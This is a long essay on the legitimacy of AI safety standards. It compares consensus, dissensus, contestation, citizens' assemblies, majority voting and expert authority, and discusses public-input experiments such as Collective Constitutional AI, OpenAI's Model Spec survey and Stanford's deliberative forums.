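The argument is appealing for a decision about one patient, but it is weaker when some people won't be persuaded. Walker and Lovat discuss parents who refuse chemotherapy for a child with an aggressive tumour. If the parents fear the child will suffer, talking may help. If they believe treatment would defy God's will and refuse to consider any argument, Walker and Lovat say they have arguably excluded themselves from the process, and the state may decide in their place. Most people would want the child treated, but the treatment is justified by the child's interest in living, not by a consensus that exists only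 because the parents no longer count. A standards committee could reach consensus in the same way, by deciding that campaigners who think nobody should be building frontier models have excluded themselves.

They are also unclear about whether discussion discovers the right answer or creates it. They approvingly quote Raus and colleagues' summary of Habermas, which says deliberation is "what *makes the answer right*". A few pages later, they say that a couple considering an abortion because of the fetus's sex would be discovering what is right in their situation, not constructing it. If discussion only discovers the right answer, people can discuss a question and still get it wrong.

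The largest difficulty is scope. Walker and Lovat claim authority only for a decision about a particular case. A general rule would need a separate discussion among different stakeholders or their representatives, whose consensus would bind the communities they came from. Every standard is a general rule, so its authority depends on how well that discussion represented people who were absent. Walker and Lovat also assume that clinicians facing a dilemma are rarely tempted to do wrong, which is not a safe assumption about a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release date.

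### Whether agreement is necessary or sufficient

Walker and Lovat were partly replying to J. C. Parker, who had written that agreement seems "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition for normative force". *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* (Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu, 2015) makes the same objection at length against some hospital guidelines, which require doctors to agree among themselves before they offer a family the option of withholding treatment.

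They describe a couple expecting a baby with serious abnormalities, including a blocked airway. Surgery would probably save the baby. The newborn specialist advising the parents and most of his colleagues thought surgery was the right course. The obstetricians, along with one specialist whose judgment he respected, thought that comfort care alone was also reasonable. Under the consensus requirement, the parents would never have heard about that option.

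Agreement isn't sufficient, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, because a group can share a bias. They point to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. If seven people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right 71 percent of the time. With 101 people, this rises to about 98 percent. But if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority of seven is right 29 percent of the time and the majority of 101 only about 2 percent. Adding members makes a badly informed committee worse. (Safety experts who all rely on the same tests aren't independent either, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.)

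Consensus is not necessary for a correct decision either, because one well-informed person with good reasons may be right when everyone else is wrong. A strict consensus rule also lets the doctor most reluctant to stop treatment decide, whatever the family believes.

Much of this criticism is about who was included in the discussion, and Habermas would agree with it. Doctors who agree without the family have not satisfied his discourse principle (D). But if Walker and Lovat use this defence, they have to concede that actual agreement can be wrong. The claim that consensus is necessary is also harder to defend, because a company that discovers its model helping someone design a pathogen ought to shut the model down whether or not any committee has discussed it.

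The objection is weaker against consensus as a source of legitimacy. A rule, such as a tax law, can be mistaken and still deserve compliance if the people bound by it had a fair chance to shape it and can still get it changed. Joshua Cohen made roughly this claim, and a standards committee needs nothing more. Six weeks of testing may be slightly too long or too short, but developers need a reason to follow the same figure until somebody finds a better one.

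### Leaving some disagreements standing

Wilkinson and colleagues would let doctors offer to limit treatment if at least one member of the team endorses this after reflection and discussion and is willing to take over the patient's care. They similarly propose that guidelines describe the range of options that responsible doctors support and let families choose among them.

They argue that basing guidelines on dissensus can make them more precise. In 2009 the American Academy of Pediatrics revised its guidance on resuscitating extremely premature babies. The committee couldn't agree on thresholds, so it removed its statements about specific weeks of pregnancy and told doctors to resuscitate when they judged a good outcome "reasonably likely". A guideline based on dissensus could have said that between 23 and 24 weeks some specialists would resuscitate and some would not, and that parents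 should hear about both views. The five firms faced the same problem when they could agree only on the word "acceptable".

The solution doesn't transfer to them, though. If one firm's endorsement were enough, the 5 percent firm would set the limit for everyone. Dissensus works in hospitals because the choice passes to the patient or the patient's representative. With a catastrophic risk, the choice would pass to the company and the risk would fall on other people. Wilkinson and colleagues accept a similar limit, since they would not let a family insist on futile treatment that uses up intensive care other patients need.

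Some disagreements about AI can safely stay open. Adults may reasonably differ on how bluntly a chatbot should discuss their religion or marriage, and a standard could require companies to let users choose. But it can't let each person choose how well a company guards against the theft of a model that could attack the power grid.

### Agreement that asks for less

In "Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals" (2006), the political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer described meta-consensus, which lies between full agreement and open disagreement. People who disagree about values can still recognise each other's values as legitimate. If they disagree about the facts, they can accept that the other side's beliefs are credible. If they prefer different policies, they can agree on which options to consider and how those options relate to one another.

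The last kind can determine whether a vote produces any result. For example, three equally large groups might have to choose between no outside testing, six weeks of testing and a ban on release. Developers like no testing best and a ban least. Researchers want six weeks, then a ban, then no testing. Campaigners want a ban, but prefer no testing to six weeks, which they think would make dangerous models look safe. A majority then prefers no testing to six weeks, another prefers six weeks to a ban, and a third prefers a ban to no testing. Whichever option is chosen, two of the three groups prefer the same alternative to it.

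If discussion persuades the campaigners that six weeks is a step towards what they want, they will rank it above no testing. Six weeks then beats both alternatives. Nobody has changed their first choice, but all three groups now see the options as points on a scale from lenient to strict. The five firms already saw their ceilings this way, so a majority vote gave them a clear answer.

However, meta-consensus alone isn't enough to settle on an option. A committee that declared every limit from 0.1 to 5 percent reasonable but didn't pick one would have accomplished very little.

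In "Should We Aim for Consensus?" (2010), John Beatty and Alfred Moore lower the demand differently, arguing that scientists on an expert panel needn't all believe its conclusion. They can agree to let it stand as the group's position because the deliberation was good, even if some still think it is wrong. Beatty and Moore call this "deliberative acceptance". They think a persistent minority that the others can't dismiss makes a panel more credible, since it forces the majority to work harder. Demanding unanimity tempts panels to hide disagreements.

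Acceptance in Beatty and Moore's sense resembles acquiescence but has a different basis. A delegate who had checked the developers' answers, found them serious but unconvincing, and agreed to let six weeks stand would have accepted it, whereas the consumer delegate simply gave up. Outsiders can tell acceptance from acquiescence only if the committee publishes the delegate's remaining objection and its reply. For safety standards, acceptance with published objections seems a better aim than full consensus, because it gives developers a definite rule and the next committee a record of what might be wrong with it.

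### Critics who prefer contestation

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks it is a mistake to seek consensus. In her view, every consensus is a temporary victory for some group and excludes someone, and calling it rational makes the exclusion harder to see. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, draw on her work and on that of Iris Marion Young and Philip Pettit. They argue that, alongside deliberation, the public needs ways to challenge decisions from outside it.

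Deliberation can exclude people in two ways. First, the participants may not represent everyone affected. For a general-purpose model, nobody knows in advance who will be affected, because new uses keep appearing. Second, the organisers may restrict the agenda. For example, a company might ask the public how its chatbot should answer political questions, but not whether it should release the chatbot.

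Cohen and Suzor say that contestation requires three things. People must be able to organise so they can pool money and expertise. Power must be divided. For a standard, this would mean that the people who write it don't also judge complaints about it. And critics need information from somewhere other than the company they are criticising. Cohen and Suzor don't expect every challenge to go through official channels, and they mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars.

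Contestation is a good remedy for harms that most people never notice. Everyone has an interest in not being harassed, but a majority may overlook a form of harassment that affects only a small group. Contestation is less reliable as a replacement for agreement, because companies can also contest rules and usually have more lawyers. If a developer could reopen the six-week clause every month, testers would never know how long they had.

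### Lafont on small panels

Eight billion people can't all join one discussion about AI safety, so many deliberative democrats favour citizens' assemblies. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the wider population, give them balanced information, and let them deliberate for several days. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting such panels decide for everyone else.

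She argues that deliberation leaves the panel with conclusions that no longer reflect what the public thinks. The panel resembles the public at the start. By the end, its members have heard evidence and arguments that nobody else has, and many have changed their minds, which is the purpose of the exercise. In a panel of 100, for instance, 70 members might begin by wanting the strictest limit on risk, and 60 might end up favouring a looser one. Most people outside the panel would still want the strict limit, and the panel would be asking them to defer blindly.

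A defender can reply that the panel shows what the public would think if it had the time. Even if it does, a person who disagrees with the result can't tell whether she would have joined the 60 or the 40. People also defer to legislators, but they can argue with them during a campaign and remove them afterwards. Lafont would still use panels to start public debates, warn of neglected problems and challenge official decisions. An assembly on AI risk could publish its reasons and oblige a regulator to answer them, without making the final decision.

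### Conditions for an AI standards process

Together, these arguments suggest five conditions. The process should include the people a standard affects, or representatives they have some reason to trust. Participants should have an equal chance to speak and to set the agenda, which usually means paying those whose employers don't. The committee should publish its reasons, answer objections in writing, and state when, or on what kind of evidence, it will reopen the text.

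*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) proposes a framework called the Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At level 0, a company or regulator decides alone. At level 1, it seeks advice through a democratic process. At level 2, the process produces a rule that takes effect unless the company or regulator amends or vetoes it by a method fixed beforehand. At level 3, the company or regulator has no veto. At level 4, specified events, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically start a binding process. At level 5, democratic bodies also control when and how these processes run.

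Abiri (2026) offers three principles in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. "Integration" means making AI rules in institutions that a community already accepts as entitled to make rules, such as legislatures and agencies. "Familiarity" means explaining the rules in forms people know and can learn to use. "Contestation" means giving anyone affected a prompt and impartial review.

| Condition | Democracy Levels | Abiri |
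|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A representative sample, usually chosen by lot | Credible representation in a recognised venue |
| Equal voice and agenda | Support for participants; the authority picks the topic at level 1 but loses that control by level 5 | Public input when rules are adopted, and petitions to change them |
| Published reasons | Records that outsiders can understand and verify | Short statements of reasons in plain language |
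| Answered objections | Outside watchdogs to which the authority responds | A duty to respond to substantial points |
| Revisability | Decisions can bind for a fixed period, such as two years | Scheduled amendments and public logs of changes |

The Democracy Levels also consider whether anyone has to act on the result, which the five conditions leave out. A company could run an exemplary consultation, publish every reason, answer every objection and then ignore the result, which would put it at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against moving up the scale too quickly, because a binding decision from a bad process is worse than bad advice. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the public.

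They see a stronger case for democratic decisions when the effects are large enough to justify the process and fall on third parties who can't reasonably opt out. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. Lafont's objection is strongest here, because the higher levels would let a panel bind people who never heard its discussions.

Abiri has a different aim and uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful. He cites survey research in China that shows how much this belief can differ from an actual right to rule. Public, consistently applied rules were enough to make even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect, but formal legality increased perceived legitimacy even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. A standards body could likewise win public acceptance with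 well-organized documents and a good website. Abiri himself warns that consultation without influence is only ceremonial. His proposed duty to respond is probably the most useful addition to the ISO and IEC rules, which already require committees to answer comments, but mainly those from their own members.

### When the public sets the failure rate

The conditions would be easier to meet if the public decided only questions of value and left the rest to engineers. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose such a division. An authority sets the maximum acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies, and engineers then test whether the system meets it. Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in order to get around. They want structured public deliberation about the rate,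 but their main precedent, aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, came largely from experts.

Suppose an AI system answers a night-time medical phone line. It fails if it tells someone with an emergency to wait until morning. After hearing from patients, nurses and the developer, a citizens' assembly recommends that the system be allowed to fail on at most one emergency call in 10,000, and a regulator adopts this limit.

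The engineers have to show that the system meets this limit. If its true failure rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of handling *n* randomly chosen emergency calls without a failure would be 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance drops below 1 percent at 46,050 calls. If the system handles 46,050 test calls without a failure, the engineers can say with 99 percent confidence that it meets the limit.

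Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a more conservative formula that would require about 230 million flawless calls here. Both methods support the same claim at the same level of confidence, so the engineers can choose whichever needs fewer calls without consulting anyone. To that extent the division of labour works well, because the assembly doesn't need to know any statistics and the engineers don't need a view on how many missed emergencies are tolerable.

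### Where the two tasks mix

Other choices that look technical also affect who gets hurt. Suppose that 5 percent of emergency callers speak English as a second language, and that the system fails one in 1,000 of them and one in 20,000 of everyone else. Its average failure rate is 0.00975 percent, just inside the limit, so it passes. But those callers face 20 times the risk other callers do and suffer slightly more than half of all failures. Levy and Perl's framework weights each kind of input by how often it occurs, which would produce this result unless someone set a separate limit for each group.

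The range of inputs raises a similar problem. If the engineers leave out calls with bad reception because they are hard to simulate, the certificate doesn't apply to people in places with poor reception. Levy and Perl give this choice jointly to regulators and developers, and they admit that a badly chosen range could certify a system against the wrong dangers. Lowering the confidence level from 99 to 95 percent also saves the developer money, because it needs only 29,956 flawless calls, but it puts callers at greater risk, because a system right at the limit is five times as likely to pass by luck.

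Before the assembly's members can choose a sensible limit, someone also has to tell them what is achievable and how it could be verified. If human nurses miss three emergencies in 10,000, an assembly that allows only one in 10,000 may keep out a system that is better than the nurses. A limit of one in a billion would require some 4.6 billion flawless test calls even by the less demanding method, which no developer could manage.

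The available tools are not ready for strict limits either. In one check on language models, the method Levy and Perl recommend came within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure. They call this highly accurate, and for many purposes it is, but the error is 17 times the failure rate the assembly allowed. They also say the method measures random errors, not deliberate attacks, so a regulator can't use it to estimate how often a determined person could get help with a weapon.

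The two tasks therefore overlap, but they are distinct enough to assign to different people. The assembly could set the limit, define what counts as a failure and decide whether each group needs its own limit. The engineers could report what each option would cost and publish every choice that shifts risk from one group to another. After a year, the assembly could reconvene to review the missed emergencies. For catastrophes, there may be no failures to count and no realistic way to sample them. An assembly can still say that a 1 percent risk is too high, but engineers can't run 46,050 trials of a catastrophe, so the assembly would also have to decide whose estimate to trust.

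## When a standard becomes majority preference

An assembly that can't agree on whose risk estimate to trust will probably take a vote. Joshua Cohen accepted such votes, provided people had exchanged reasons first. If they haven't, the standard's only justification is that a majority of those asked preferred it.

### What a count leaves out

Suppose a company asks 1,000 people whether its chatbot should say how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and 620 say no. A nurse then asks the chatbot how much is dangerous. If the 620 were worried about suicide, the chatbot could perhaps answer someone who has proved she is a nurse. If they were worried that chatbots get doses wrong, it shouldn't answer even her. The company knows only how many people said no, not why, so it can't tell whether the chatbot should answer her.

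A vote count also doesn't measure how much is at stake for each voter. The company might ask how its AI agent should confirm large payments, and 800 people might choose a phone call over a text message because it saves a few seconds. Twenty of the other 200 are deaf and can't take the call. Their votes count no more than anyone else's, even though they would lose the service altogether.

Majorities on related questions can also contradict one another, even when every voter is consistent.

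### The discursive dilemma

A panel of three must order a pause if a model has crossed a danger threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. Amara thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the model has crossed the threshold but its safeguards are adequate. Chloe thinks the safeguards are inadequate but the model is below the threshold.

| | Threshold crossed? | Safeguards inadequate? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
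| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel finds, by two votes to one each time, that the model is dangerous, that its safeguards are inadequate, and that no pause is required. Its own rule forbids that combination. No member has reasoned badly, but only Amara is in the majority on both danger and safeguards.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that it can affect any group that answers connected questions. In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each supports the purchase only if they believe that the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different condition and accepts the other two, so a two-to-one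 majority accepts every condition, but all three oppose the purchase.

The contradiction can also arise from votes taken months apart. In January, a standards committee might vote that outsiders must test every modified model for six weeks before release. In June, it might vote that developers must release a fix for any serious flaw within two weeks. Since a fix modifies the model, no developer could obey both rules. Committees that revise a standard one clause at a time are especially likely to create such contradictions.

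List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered groups that judge at least two separate claims and whether both are true together, and whose members each have complete and consistent opinions and accept whatever follows from them. No procedure can guarantee that the group's opinions will meet the same conditions if the procedure also accepts every possible combination of members' opinions, ignores who holds which opinion, and settles each question by the same formula, using only the votes on that question.

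### What a panel can do about it

The panel has to give up something on that list. The simplest choice is to stop treating the questions alike. The panel can vote on the two conditions and apply the rule to the results, which List and Pettit call the premise-driven approach. It would then order a pause. Under the conclusion-driven approach, it would vote only on the pause and reject it.

Voting on the conditions usually seems better for a safety standard, because the developer learns what the panel thinks is wrong and the next panel can use the same findings. But it can produce a decision that nobody wants, as it would for the three employees. It also gives members a reason to misreport their views. Ben, who opposes a pause, could prevent one by claiming that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

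The choice of approach also affects how cautious the panel is. When a pause requires both conditions, voting on each one leads to a pause whenever a direct vote on the pause would, and sometimes when it wouldn't. If either condition is enough, the reverse is true. A panel should therefore choose its approach before it considers a particular model. Otherwise, members who dislike the outcome can switch approaches or overturn one of the findings that led to it.

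The panel could also treat its members differently, for example by letting specialists in model testing decide the threshold and security specialists decide the safeguards. This works if the panel can agree on who the specialists are.

A two-thirds voting threshold would not prevent the contradiction, because each of the panel's three findings has exactly two-thirds support. A higher threshold would prevent it, because all three findings could then pass only if at least one person supported them all, which no consistent person could do. But none of the panel's findings would pass under that threshold.

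Discussion can also remove the problem. If Ben persuades Chloe that the safeguards are good, the three can be ordered from most to least worried, with Ben in the middle. The majority then agrees with Ben on every question, so its views are consistent because his are. The panel finds that the model has crossed the threshold, that its safeguards are adequate and that no pause is needed. No procedure can guarantee that discussion will produce such an ordering, but the possibility is a practical reason to hold a discussion before counting votes.

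### Scoring agreement across groups

Some consultation tools count votes in ways meant to protect minorities. One is Polis, an open-source website that Taiwan's government has used to consult people about regulating Uber. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a map, then divides them into two to five opinion groups (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

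Polis estimates what share of each group agrees with a statement, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose there are two groups, one of 900 people and one of 100.

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the group of 900 | 95 percent | 70 percent |
| Agreement in the group of 100 | 20 percent | 70 percent |
| Agreement overall | 87.5 percent | 70 percent |
| Product of the group shares | 0.19 | 0.49 |

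Statement A has more supporters in total, 875 to 700, but Statement B scores higher when the two groups' shares of support are multiplied, because a low share in either group lowers the product. Small and colleagues say multiplying the shares helps protect people from the "tyranny of the majority".

The protection departs from the principle of one person, one vote. One more supporter in the small group raises statement B's score nine times as much as one more in the large group. That inequality may be justified as a way to stop 900 people from always overruling the same 100.

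Polis's consensus score also protects only minorities that vote differently across many statements. If deaf people make up 5 percent of both groups, and everyone else agrees that phone calls should confirm payments, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and Polis would present it as a point of consensus.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public participation in technology, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns by comparing possible answers against a written list of principles, the "constitution". Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing list, and Huang, Liao and colleagues asked the public for a new one (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

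The team recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the country by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. They wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants voted on at least 30 statements and could then add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

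Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers then selected statements from the highest cross-group score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's constitution, so that the training would be likely to work. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

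They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and human raters found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

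The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on rules the public supplied. It is weaker evidence that the model followed those rules, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle.

The process was also more a poll than a deliberation. Participants could read one another's statements but not reply to them, and Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion in future. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is a little unfair, because statement A would have passed under a simple majority but not under the cross-group score. But both methods count only votes, not the reasons for them.

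Both can also produce conflicting principles. Participants voted on each statement separately, and the researchers left the trade-offs to the model. For example, if "be as helpful as possible" and "avoid all harm" both passed, the public would have given no guidance on how to answer a question about painkillers.

The Collective Intelligence Project kept editorial control of the consultation, according to the news site Democracy Technologies, so Anthropic didn't choose the statements alone. The organisers still decided what the consultation was about. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. This made sense for a training experiment, but it let participants influence only how the chatbot talked, not what Anthropic built.

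Anthropic had not promised to adopt the results, and the model was experimental. But the company's documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, says that it added a principle, drawn from this research, that encourages respect for disability rights.

### Whether the scoring selects bland statements

If two groups agree with a statement at the same rate, a score of 0.723 requires about 85 percent agreement in each. A statement fails if more than 28 percent of either group does not agree, however popular it is in the other. Neither statement A nor statement B would have entered the constitution.

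It is hard to write a definite rule that so few people dislike. "Choose the response that is most friendly" passed, and so did a principle about acting as "humanity's helpers". Neither rules out anything a company would otherwise do, since companies already try to make their chatbots friendly. Huang and colleagues found little polarization and took this as a sign of common ground, but they also acknowledge Sunstein's point that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

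Some of the principles that passed were substantive. Under one, the model should avoid giving information unless it is highly confident the information is valid, which would rule out a lot of what chatbots say. The principle on disability is also more specific than a call for kindness.

The scoring only partly explains why statements like "Be respectful" do well. They would do well under almost any method of counting, because nobody has a reason to vote against them. The cross-group score further disadvantages statements that are specific but divisive, and the high cut-off makes this worse. The researchers chose the cut-off of 85 percent agreement to match the length of an existing document, not because that level has any special importance.

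Blandness matters less if general principles are enough to train a safe model. *C3AI* cites research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control over behaviour. A short list of statements most people agree with may therefore prevent the worst answers, but it will do little to settle the cases people argue about.

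One remedy is to ask people about particular cases. Someone who has just endorsed "be respectful" would then have to choose between two replies to a user who insists the earth is flat. Huang and colleagues suggest something like this for future work, and OpenAI tried it in 2025.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Spec.

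Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate how much participants would have liked the Spec, because OpenAI chose the prompts and the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement.

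This was a poll, since participants didn't discuss their answers with one another, but it gave OpenAI their reasons as well as their rankings. A researcher who read the responses inferred that people wanted the chatbot to notice indirect hints of suicidal intent. An automated method that looked for patterns of disagreement missed this. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and smooth over disagreement. Minority views can therefore be lost from a consultation before any votes are counted.

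OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It didn't check with the participants that the final wording matched what they had meant. This process counts as advice on the Democracy Levels scale.

OpenAI had some good reasons not to treat the rankings as binding. A participant who approves of one persuasive political message hasn't considered what happens when a company can send ten million of them. People who ranked replies containing erotica didn't have to weigh the risk to children. But in both cases, OpenAI's staff decided which of the public's preferences were too poorly informed to follow. Participants might have reached the same conclusion if they had been told about these risks and given time to discuss them.

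### Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents in small groups and questioned experts at a forum run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project, and academics and campaign groups checked the briefing materials for balance.

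Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. In discussion, they became more open to the riskier tasks if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

The condition about approval shows what discussion can add. A company that asked only whether agents should handle people's money might have found a majority against it without learning what would change their minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some support for this view of deliberation, finding that changes of opinion were related to people taking up well-reasoned arguments. Lafont's objection still applies because everyone outside the forum missed the discussion.

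The agenda came largely from the industry. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised feedback on "complex questions the AI industry is considering". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions: how people should use agents, and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that companies will release agents. In DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, the organisation's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, complains more broadly that AI companies set the agenda for their consultations and often keep key questions off it.

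A month earlier, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had instead taken its agenda from legislators. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law. The lab also compared participants with control groups, which makes it easier to tell whether discussion or something in the news changed their opinions.

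It is harder to find anything the companies changed because of the Industry-Wide Forum. In its account, updated in March 2026, Meta calls the results important but doesn't name a product or policy that changed because of them. Stanford's announcement doesn't name one either. The companies may have used the findings privately, but participants have no way to check.

Stanford also announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* describes an invitation-only symposium that Stanford scheduled for 27 July, before the forum. Industry leaders, researchers and policymakers could submit papers, and the organisers planned to produce guidelines for building AI agents. A symposium like this may give better technical advice than the public could, but it isn't a public consultation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the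 Model Spec* still described collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism the company was investing in.

Alice Siu, who helps run the Stanford lab, argued in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that voluntary experiments aren't enough and that policymakers should create incentives for deliberation. Her own forum supports this, since none of the six companies involved had to respond to its findings.

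### The case for majority rule

Despite these problems, majority voting has a serious defence. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for votes between two options, simple majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single voter who changes her mind break a tie.

Unanimity fails May's test because it doesn't treat the options alike. Suppose testers find a serious flaw in a model due for release on Friday, and a committee of seven must agree unanimously to delay it. One member can let the release go ahead by refusing to agree. If the committee had to be unanimous to allow the release, one member could block it forever. Either way, whoever prefers the default has more power than everyone else. This is how the most lenient firm in the five-firm example could keep its own limit.

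In *The Dignity of Legislation* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that majority decision respects people because it gives each person's view equal weight without asking anyone to play down a disagreement for the sake of consensus. With a majority vote, the consumer delegate who gave up at the tenth meeting could have voted no and kept her opinion. Huang and colleagues defend their method on related grounds, citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel's idea that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair process.

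Cross-group scoring has some of the same weakness as unanimity. When a statement misses the cut-off, the chatbot still has to respond when the subject comes up, and its response depends on training that the company designed. If 70 percent of both groups want a chatbot to correct conspiracy theories and the statement is dropped, the company makes a decision that a majority vote would have left to the public.

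But majority rule treats people equally only if they have a vote, and the public has none when firms vote among themselves. May's conditions also allow the same people to lose every time. Someone who loses a vote on one clause and wins on the next has a good reason to accept both results. Deaf users who lose every vote about phone calls have much less reason to accept the results. They may need a guarantee that no majority can remove, such as a right to confirm payments by text.

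Where no such group is at risk, a consultation could use cross-group scores to find the statements that divide people, have participants discuss them, and then put them to a majority vote. OpenAI instead concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and Anthropic's experiment dropped divisive statements. Both companies kept control of the most contested questions.

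## When a standard becomes an elite pronouncement

A standard is an elite pronouncement if its only support is the standing or power of those who issued it. People who doubt the issuers have little reason to follow it. This is a problem for a company that decides the most contested questions itself, even if it can point out, usually correctly, that its staff understand the models better than the public does.

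### The argument from expertise

People who defend such standards usually rely on an argument with four premises.

1. Some people know far more than others about how AI models fail and how to prevent it.
2. These experts agree on a standard.
3. Their agreement is good evidence that the standard is right.
4. If a standard is probably right, its authors are entitled to have others follow it.

If all four are true, everyone else should follow the standard, whether or not anyone consulted them.

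The first premise is true of many facts. A security engineer at a frontier developer knows which attacks have worked against its models, and a member of parliament usually doesn't. But a standard also depends on judgments outside the engineer's expertise. Suppose she shows that six more weeks of testing would reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. She can't determine from her training whether 1 percent is low enough.

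The second premise depends on who counts as an expert. Developers' staff, academics who criticise the developers and doctors who use the models at work all know something relevant. A committee can often reach agreement by leaving one of these groups out.

### Knowing better and the right to rule

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues against the fourth premise. He grants that some people probably know better than others what a society should do, but he denies that this makes them its rightful rulers. He replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy."

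An electrician visiting a friend might notice that the wiring next door is dangerous. The neighbour ought to listen to her, but she has no right to go in and replace it. A city inspector who knows less about wiring can order the repair, because elected representatives gave him that power and the neighbour can appeal.

Estlund argues that being better informed doesn't entitle people to power, because any method of picking out knowledgeable people may also pick out people who share a bias. If only university graduates could vote, voters might know more on average and still govern worse, because they overlooked problems that graduates rarely have. Nobody has to prove that such a bias exists, since Estlund thinks power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and a reasonable person can suspect a bias that nobody has yet identified. People who build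 frontier models are well paid and often own shares in their employers, so suspecting them of a shared bias isn't far-fetched.

If suspicion were enough to deny a body authority, though, central banks and drug regulators would have none either. Estlund can reply that legislatures created those bodies and can abolish them, so their power doesn't come from expertise alone. A private standards body would need a comparable source of authority.

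The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives experts more credit. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate for someone who would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying its directives than by relying on her own judgment. A start-up with three engineers and no biologist would probably prevent more misuse by adopting the experts' tests than by inventing its own. On Raz's account, those experts have some authority over the start-up's testing, but less over a rival that knows as much as they do. Raz made an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and how much danger a society accepts for the sake of progress may be one of them.

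A voluntary standard can expose people to risks they never agreed to take. If it accepts a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the people who live with a model after its release bear that risk as surely as if a law had allowed it. A standards body can also reply that it rules nobody because companies are free to ignore it, but that does not address the risk to these people.

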